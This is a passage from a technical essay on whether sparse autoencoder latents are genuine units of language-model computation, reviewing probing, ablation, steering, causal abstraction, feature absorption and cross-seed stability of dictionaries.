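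Readers also don't use the columns in Grindrod's analogy to read a word. If later layers of a model respond to one component of an activation independently of the rest, there is much better reason to call that component a part. Accurate reconstruction cannot establish this, because an SAE can achieve it without any information about how the model uses the activation.

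## What do probing, ablation and steering show?

Researchers need more than reconstruction to find out which parts of an activation a model uses. They train probes, and they also remove something from the activations (ablation) or add a direction to them (steering) and watch the output. These methods all bear on the test of causal role, but each supports a fairly narrow conclusion.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain these limits using refusal as an example. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because something else in an earlier layer may affect both these activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts, it doesn't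 follow that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model. An average over many prompts also doesn't establish what would have happened on a particular one.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w · h + b, where the vector w and the number b are learned from labelled examples. Some researchers instead set w to the difference in means, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

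A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Suppose we want to know whether a model represents parts of speech. For the control task, we give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, so that "bank" is always 7 and "run" is always 3. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. The gap between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks is its selectivity. An accuracy of 97 per cent on parts of speech would tell us little about the model if the probe also reached 95 per cent on the arbitrary tags, but much more if it reached only 60 per cent.

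We can't count features with a probe, even a selective one, because the researcher decides how many directions to look for by choosing the labels.

### Removing, adding and copying

Let v be a direction of length one. To ablate it, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

To steer, they add a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other. They can copy a whole activation or just its value along v. If that value is q in the other run, the patched activation is

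h′ = h + (q − v · h)v

Patching keeps the value of v · h within the range that real prompts produce, whereas steering can push it to any size.

Ablation can mislead when other parts of the network do the same job. Suppose that components A and B both signal that a name is unfamiliar, and the model declines to answer if either is active. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still works, so testing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Removing both and then restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the model instead needs both components, removing either one stops it from declining, and restoring only one after removing both has no effect.

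Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measure removal and restoration separately. They point to earlier ablation studies in which later components compensated for edited attention heads. Editing a direction at one location can also show only a small part of its overall effect. When they set a refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, refusals of instructions fell by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 points when they ablated it at every layer and position.

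### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues' *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides some of the best evidence that single latents have a causal role. They asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as the director of *12 Angry Men*. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that were active at the end of the names in one class but not the other. To find latents that generalized, they ranked each one by its worst result across the four types of entity.

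The best unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men". When the researchers added its direction to the activations of the model's chat version, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity latent made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction.

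They also traced part of the mechanism. They patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones and found attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. These heads put more weight on known names, and adding the unknown-entity latent reduced that weight even when the name was known. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries came from the base model, before the chat training that encourages such refusals, so that training seems to have reused an existing signal. This is roughly what one would expect if the latents corresponded to real units.

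The interventions were very large, though, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. If the two are at right angles, their sum is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the original activation. Because the model rescales its activations before each module, the original content would then reach the next module at about 45 per cent of its usual strength. An edit of this size could change behaviour through computations that the latent does not normally affect.

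### The same latents at natural strength

Che and Li tested this possibility on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed the published effect. With steering, the model declined to answer 79 per cent of questions about unknown entities, up from 33 per cent. They then set the unknown-entity latent to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the end of the name. The share it declined rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Pushing the latent beyond any value seen on unedited prompts raised the share by 12 points.

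They also used games, films and other entities with two names, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the known-entity latent's value. Copying the full activation from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the whole gain. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The activation at that position therefore contained useful information beyond this latent's value.

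To compare different representations, Che and Li took matched prompts about known and unknown entities and measured the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer. Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown prompt into the known one, and removal does the reverse. Each score is the resulting change in how often the model declines, as a fraction of the natural difference. For rescue, they edited an earlier layer, restored the feature's natural value later in the model, and measured how much of the edit's effect this reversed. They ran the same tests on 147 latents that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia 70M, this time measuring the model's preference for a singular or plural verb.

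| Representation | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement latents together | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Difference in means, known–unknown | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Difference in means, known–unknown | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

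The natural difference in Gemma was 28 percentage points, of which installing the unknown-entity latent accounted for about 3. None of the four single-latent results differed reliably from zero. The test can detect real effects, since it did so for the agreement latents. In Llama, the difference in means is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but the model hardly depends on it at that position, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Gemma shows the opposite pattern.

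These results are compatible with the fall in refusals that Ferrando and colleagues saw when they altered all the matrices, because that change blocked the direction throughout the model, whereas Che and Li edited one token at one layer. The published latents may well contribute to the behaviour, but the evidence no longer supports treating either of them as the unit that controls it.

Work on newer models also finds a gap between detection and control. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino looked for a similar latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best one distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe and 0.859 for a difference in means. The uncertainty was large enough that Vicentino treats the latent and the probes as statistically indistinguishable. Steering the latent did not make refusals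 better match what the model knew.

Ablating 200 latents together had a much larger effect than ablating random sets of the same size, which at first looked like success. But when Vicentino had the answers checked, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to none. The latents clearly affected the output, but ablating them made the model confabulate. A comparison with random latents can't show whether an effect is the intended one.

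Steering failed on Qwen but worked on Gemma 4 12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Gemma along a familiarity direction raised its refusal rate for well-known entities from 24 to 100 per cent and cut it for real but unknown ones from 81 per cent to zero. Steering along a different direction in a later layer also suppressed refusals, without changing the familiarity signal. So there is good evidence that models represent whether a name is familiar, but the best direction for controlling how they respond to it varies.

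### Labels, selection and steering

A causal effect can also expose a wrong label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduces the basic results of Anthropic's work in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

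Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". The activations and the intervention both suggest that the latent tracks the letters "coff", so it has a consistent causal role, but not the one its label implies.

Other cases were less orderly. Slightly amplifying a tennis latent changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification produced tennis. Amplifying another coffee latent produced coffee at a strength of 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, but the researchers could not tell them apart by testing words chosen to fit each label. These selected examples do not show how common such problems are, but they do show that the effect of amplifying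 a feature can depend on the strength used.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards given concepts. A language model rated each response for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that mentioned the concept but ignored the instruction scored badly. Prompting worked best for steering, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both steering and detecting concepts.

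In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute much of this weakness to poor labels. They relabelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange forums. For example, a latent that was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" might get that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each latent. In several forums, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices, but fell short of prompting.

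The selection procedure included a measure of each latent's effect on the output, but leaving it out made little difference. For these latents, activity on a topic was a good guide to causal effect, which gives some support to the object view. This is much weaker evidence about the thousands of latents that did not match a tag.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ordinary linear probes with probes restricted to SAE latents for detecting harmful requests. The ordinary probes did better, especially on kinds of data absent from training. If the latents were the model's own units for harmful intent, a few of them should have been enough. The result counts more clearly against those SAEs than against the object view, because an SAE can miss units that exist. Similarly, prompting may beat steering simply because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

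### An intervention through an unused route

Even a patch with natural values can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues called this the subspace illusion, and a network with three hidden units can illustrate it. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is dormant because it is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

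The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units equally. Its value rises and falls with x because the first unit does. If we run the network on the input 1 and patch in this direction's value from a run on the input 3, we add 1 to each of the first two units.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, direction patched from input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
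| Input 1, unit 1 patched from input 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, unit 2 patched from input 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the direction changes the output from 1 to 3, as we would expect if the network stored x there. But the third unit still holds 1. The patch used the first unit's correlation with x to activate the second unit, which ordinary inputs never activate. Patching either unit on its own has no effect, so testing them separately exposes the problem.

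Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice were artefacts of how that group trained and evaluated its directions. The reply doesn't change the arithmetic above, and the two groups disagree about which real cases should be called illusions. Che and Li note that Makelov and colleagues built their examples inside MLPs, whose output matrices ignore some directions, and thought the problem was less likely in the residual stream. Che and Li edited the residual stream in their own tests, but concede that a natural value along one direction can still combine with the rest of an activation to form a state that no prompt would produce.

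### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers sometimes use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that a direction matters. The algorithm has named variables, and an alignment map translates activations into values of those variables and back. Researchers replace one variable's value with its value on another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. If the outputs agree for all such replacements, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map.

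How much this shows depends on which maps we allow. With a linear map, each variable corresponds to a fixed direction or subspace. If representations need not be linear, it seems fair to allow nonlinear maps too. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, keeps them in separate hidden units and outputs 1 if either is 1. Someone proposes that it first computes p, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and q, which is 1 if both are, and then outputs 1 if p or q is 1. This algorithm gives the right answers, but the network has no units for p and q. An unrestricted map can still assign the right p and q to each of the four hidden states, along with a tag that tells the states apart.

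Swaps can produce combinations that no input does, such as p = 1 and q = 1. The algorithm outputs 1 in that case, so the map sends the combination to an unused hidden state from which the network also outputs 1. Such states are available because hidden units can take any value between 0 and 1, as well as values outside that range. Every swap now gives the predicted output, but only because the map's builder put the algorithm into it. Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches even for language models with random weights that could not do the task.

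Allowing only linear maps rules out this sort of construction and makes a match informative again. But this restriction is an assumption about how networks represent things, and the swaps cannot justify it. An analyst who expects features to be directions will test for directions, and a successful test shows that describing features as directions works, but not that it is the only description that works.

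### Existence and boundaries

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that being able to use something to produce effects is a reason to believe it exists. The agreement latents in Pythia are a good candidate by this criterion. Copying their values from a singular prompt to a plural one reproduces 95 per cent of the natural difference in verb preference, so the model very probably uses information about grammatical number that these latents carry. It is harder to say whether they are one feature or several. The experiment treats 147 latents in six locations as one feature because the researchers grouped them, but the result would fit one distributed feature, 147 small ones or a smaller set that produces most of the effect.

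Che and Li also compared two ways of setting the latents to given values. One adds multiples of the dictionary entries to the activation, and the other searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder return the requested values. The search matched those values far more accurately, but it lowered installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, because later layers use the whole activation and not the SAE's description of it.

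Boundaries are hard to find by intervention for a mathematical reason too. For a small α, adding αv changes an output score by approximately

α(g · v)

where g records how sensitive the score is to each entry of the activation. Only directions perpendicular to g have no first-order effect. If v works, so do countless directions near it, and many that are far from it. An effect alone therefore cannot single out v as the feature. A specific effect at natural strength, with little change to anything else, narrows the options, but still may not leave only one.

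Narrowing the possible interpretations further depends on which cases researchers can compare. Joshi and colleagues offer the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also describe a method that can provably recover concepts from pairs of texts in which different concepts change. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method recovers a mixture of the two. To find out whether a model represents them separately, researchers need texts in which one changes and the other stays the same.

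## Can features be divided into smallest units?

The agreement latents in Pythia could be one feature or 147, and we can't determine which by copying their values. If features had smallest units, as chemical compounds have atoms, researchers would know where to stop dividing and what to count. One way to look for such units is to train increasingly large dictionaries on the same activations and check whether the latents settle into a stable list, which they haven't so far.

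### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's 2023 dictionaries. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary instead had three latents, one for the letters in base64 text, one for the digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary characters. Splitting can be harmless, since an analyst who wants to find base64 can use all three latents together.

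Absorption causes more trouble. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter, a property with a definite right answer. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its dictionary entry contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Ablating this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from its entry. The model was using the information that "short" starts with S, but anyone who relied on the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

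This happens because compound entries can lower the sparsity penalty. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length one, with s representing "starts with S" and t representing the rest of what distinguishes "short". The activation for "short" is s + t. With the entries s and t, both latents fire at strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If we replace t with the combined entry (s + t)/√2, that latent alone rebuilds the activation at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The replacement has no drawback elsewhere, because "short" always starts with S and so t never occurs without s. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it developed the same kind of gap when one feature occurred only together with another.

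They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They expected their measure to undercount absorption because it required the general latent to be completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, therefore extended the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

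A general latent can also replace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. Suppose each kind of fruit has the direction v + αr, where v is common to all fruit, r is peculiar to that kind, and α sets the size of the peculiar part. All these directions are perpendicular and have length one. If k kinds are active together and each active latent costs λ, then k specific latents rebuild the activation exactly at a cost of kλ. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. It is the cheaper option when λ exceeds

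α²k/(k − 1)

With three kinds active and α at 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. With only one kind active, the specific latent is better at any penalty, provided the dictionary has room for it. So a dictionary's level of detail depends partly on how often related things occur together in the text.

### Bleggs and rubes

A toy example illustrates the choice between levels. A network has to label pictures as blue eggs ("bleggs"), blue cubes ("blubes"), red eggs ("reggs") or red cubes ("rubes"). One layer represents colour as +1 for red or −1 for blue, and shape as +1 for a cube or −1 for an egg. The next layer combines the two numbers to select one of the four names. We test the network on twenty pictures, five of each type.

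The layer also represents some minor clues, such as whether the surface is furry or slightly translucent. Suppose one clue has the value 0.5 for bleggs and rubes and −0.5 for the other two types. Suppose each picture also has small peculiarities of its own, in further dimensions, with a squared length of 0.04. We can describe the layer with two property features, four object features, or one feature for each of the twenty pictures. The last column of the table shows the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 for each active feature.

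| Description | Features | Active per picture | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Four types of object | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Twenty single pictures | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The longest list wins, although we built the network to use colour and shape. Part of its advantage comes from the minor clues, which the two properties can't reproduce. But even without any clues or peculiarities, when all three descriptions are exact, the two-property description has twice the penalty of the others because two features are active in every picture. (An ordinary SAE has no negative strengths, so it would need separate latents for red, blue, cube and egg, but two would still be active each time.)

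The longer lists are still true, and they can be useful. If the network treats all reggs alike, a tester can check four cases instead of every possible picture, much as software testers divide inputs into classes. For some knowledge, a separate entry for each item may be the best description. A model that knows celebrities' birthdays has probably memorised them one by one, and there may be no simpler properties it works them out from. But the example shows that we can't assume the best-scoring dictionary lists the network's own variables.

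### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough SAE would find what they call canonical units. A set of canonical units would be unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members don't divide into smaller ones. The researchers trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

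"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one, a method it calls stitching. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and the paper calls it novel. If a latent makes the reconstruction worse, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice. That latent, often together with related ones, then replaces its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

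Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their similarity to those in the smaller one. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding all of them reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had nothing similar. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Larger dictionaries kept adding information. The error fell with each doubling in size, though by shrinking amounts, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

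The figure of 657 depends on the cut-off, and for Gemma 0.4 worked better than 0.7. We would also expect error to fall steadily if a model had a fixed but very long list of features, many of them rare. Stitching shows that the dictionaries tested were incomplete, but it doesn't rule out a complete one.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the SAE had combined features instead of splitting them. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each dictionary entry from a smaller set of "meta-latents". For one GPT-2 dictionary, it used 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct 49,152 entries, with about four active per entry, and explained 55 per cent of their variance.

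The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the latent's own description out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the 3,072 latents of an ordinary SAE, so a latent from a large dictionary is roughly a sum of latents from a small one.

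This is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but 45 per cent of the variance remains unexplained. Some of the pieces also look more like associations than parts. For example, the entry for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities. The test of indivisibility is whether components have separate effects on the model's output, and the method doesn't settle this for the "German" and "science" components of the Einstein entry because it analyses directions and their labels.

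Enlarging a dictionary divides features into ones that apply to fewer passages, while decomposing its entries divides them into components. "Einstein" applies to fewer passages than "scientist" but has more components, and latents tend to become more composite as they become narrower. Anyone looking for the smallest units therefore has to specify whether they mean the features that apply to the fewest passages or the ones with the fewest components.

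Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than Anthropic's.

### Nested dictionaries

If general and specific features are both real, a good dictionary should contain both, but the sparsity rule makes them compete. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs to reduce this competition. The paper's main SAE, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. Training minimises the sum of the five errors. If the latent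 for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and a specialised latent outside the group fires on "short" in its place, the smallest group's reconstruction gets worse.

With an average of 40 active latents, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the standard one needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had some for particular names, but also kept a general one that still fired on those names. Nesting made reconstruction slightly worse (70 per cent of the variance instead of 72) and increased training time by about 50 per cent.

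These results suggest that absorption comes largely from the training rule. They also allow a version of the object view without a single smallest level, because "female name" and "Lily" can both be features, related as general to specific. But the researchers chose the number and sizes of the levels. Using ten levels instead of five reduced absorption slightly but lowered interpretability scores and the language model's performance with the reconstructed activations. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents through ordinary dictionaries of increasing size, some narrow latents matched several broader ones, so the levels didn't form a simple tree. And in models trained on chess and Othello, where the board state provides known features to look for, nested SAEs did no better than other designs.

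Nesting also made latents less composite, but not atomic. In a comparison of dictionaries with 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55 per cent of the variance in the standard latents and 42 per cent in the nested ones.

### Atomic interpretable units

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls a unit atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly, without dividing it further at the chosen level of detail. In this framework, units should match concepts one to one and cover all the relevant concepts. None should be dead, and only a few should be active on any input. A different level of detail would call for different units, so an atomic unit need not be indivisible in principle.

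Zhang and Wang applied these criteria to more than 600 SAEs, mostly for small models such as GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Most earlier evaluations gave every latent equal weight, although a few latents often account for much of the activation. They therefore ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. They then had a language model write a description of each sampled latent and use it to order three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

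For the most dominant quarter of latents, the order was right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. Zhang and Wang interpret this as hidden polysemanticity: some of the latents that matter most to the reconstruction mix several concepts, even though averages over the whole dictionary look good. The difference is small and was absent in two of the seven SAE designs, but it persisted when they compared latents that fired equally often, and it also appeared in nested SAEs. The scores depend on a language model's descriptions, so a latent with one subtle meaning could also look mixed.

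The evidence of redundancy is more concrete. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose dictionary entries had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the dominant latents had 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one pair, from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Pythia 160M, one latent fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their entries had a cosine similarity of 0.74, even though the latents fired 316 and 57 times, respectively, and only 7 times together. When the researchers added each latent's direction to 18 prompts at positions where neither latent was naturally active, both usually made the same word more likely, and their overall effects on the output were almost parallel.

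Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The two latents count as separate features if we go by when they fire, but they make nearly the same contribution to the model. Counting latents can therefore overstate the number of features, even when every latent has a clear label.

### No smallest units, or units that SAEs miss?

Splitting and absorption can both occur when smallest units exist by construction, so neither shows that such units are absent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example with three atoms, for "pet", "cat" and "dog". The activation for a cat is the sum of "pet" and "cat", and for a dog it is the sum of "pet" and "dog". A dictionary with one entry learns a mixture of all three atoms that fires for both animals. With two entries, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no entry fires for both. With three, it can represent each atom separately.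 On this theory, SAEs often learn "molecules", or combinations of atoms, and apparent feature splitting is a change in how the dictionary groups the same atoms.

But the two-entry dictionary already reconstructs both animals exactly with one latent active, so in this small example the sparsity penalty gives no reason to learn the atoms. A larger dictionary won't help unless the training method or the data favour the separate parts. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies directly, likewise argues that compound latents prevent SAEs from finding an atomic and unique set of features. If this diagnosis is right, better methods should find the units that current ones miss. The sharp fall in absorption with nested dictionaries is some evidence for it.

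That success is limited, however, because the improved dictionaries still contain compounds and near-duplicates on real models. The evidence weighs strongly against the idea that ordinary SAEs will find the atoms if they are made large enough. It doesn't yet favour the view that atoms don't exist over the view that nobody has found them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also leave open whether there is a uniquely correct dictionary.

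An intervention could help us tell whether the blegg network works with colour and shape or has memorised twenty pictures. We could reverse the colour value for one blegg and leave everything else alone. A network that works with colour and shape should then answer "regg", whichever blegg we chose, but we would have no reason to expect this if it had memorised the pictures. The result may be less clear in real models. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added directions to Pythia 160M's activations, the direction for a family of concepts and the directions for its members raised the score of the family's name by the same median amount. This showed that the model could use this group of directions, but not whether its unit was the family or the member.

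## Do independent training runs find the same features?

Even a compound feature could be a genuine unit if every training run found it. Researchers test this by training several SAEs on the same activations, each with a different random seed.

### Matching latents

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers usually compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. In many-to-one matching, they pair each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several latents share that partner. In one-to-one matching, they use each latent only once and find the pairing with the highest total similarity using the Hungarian algorithm. If one dictionary has three near-duplicate latents for percentage signs and the other has only one, many-to-one matching finds a good partner for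 all three, while one-to-one matching pairs two of them with other latents.

By convention, two latents match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a match is very unlikely to be an accident. But two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and only about half of one latent's squared length lies along the other. The latents for "the" and for possessives in Pythia 160M had a cosine of 0.74, so this rule would treat them as the same feature if they came from different dictionaries.

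### Shared and orphan latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched latents one-to-one between two SAEs, once by encoder vector and once by dictionary entry, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

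Most of the other latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had no close partner. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the share of latents without a counterpart only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries, and the trend suggested that some would never have one.

Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but some orphans had clear meanings too. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

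Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs than smaller ones. We would expect the opposite if each run found a different selection of features because the model has more than a dictionary can hold, which is an explanation that suits the object view. Overlap also fell when more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima.

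### How often does a latent return?

Comparing two runs doesn't show whether a particular latent was unlucky or almost never returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They took one run as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

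pᵢ = (number of other runs that contain a match for latent i) / 95

They compared only the dictionary entries, using many-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7. The average probability of a match was about 0.75, so we would expect about three quarters of one dictionary's latents to match a latent in another. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model, the location within it and the matching rule all differ. Letting several latents share a match explains little of the gap, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches.

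About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, returning in at most 5 per cent. The study focuses on the contrast between these two groups. More than a third of the latents fell between the cut-offs, though some only just missed the upper one, so the latents do not divide cleanly into real features and accidents.

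The stable and unstable latents responded to different things. Automatic explanations of stable latents often mentioned phrases (such as "no longer" and similar negations), grammatical roles or broad topics. Explanations of unstable latents more often mentioned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its explanation alone 88 per cent of the time.

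Gerasimov and colleagues also set some latents to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Stable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. To compensate, the researchers zeroed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, in separate tests. Zeroing the unstable latents still did much less damage. The stable latents evidently account for most of the latents' effect on ordinary text, but zeroing a latent that matters only in rare situations would barely change an average over such text.

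More training did not eliminate the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Its size varied a good deal between models and layers. With 16,384 latents, it made up 22 per cent of the dictionary at layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 1.3 per cent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

### The same space with different directions

A latent may not reappear because the new dictionary describes the same part of the activation space with different directions. For example, three perpendicular unit vectors, A, B and C, can be rotated by 60 degrees about their common diagonal, the line that makes equal angles with all three. The table gives the cosines between the old and new directions.

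| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| B′ | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
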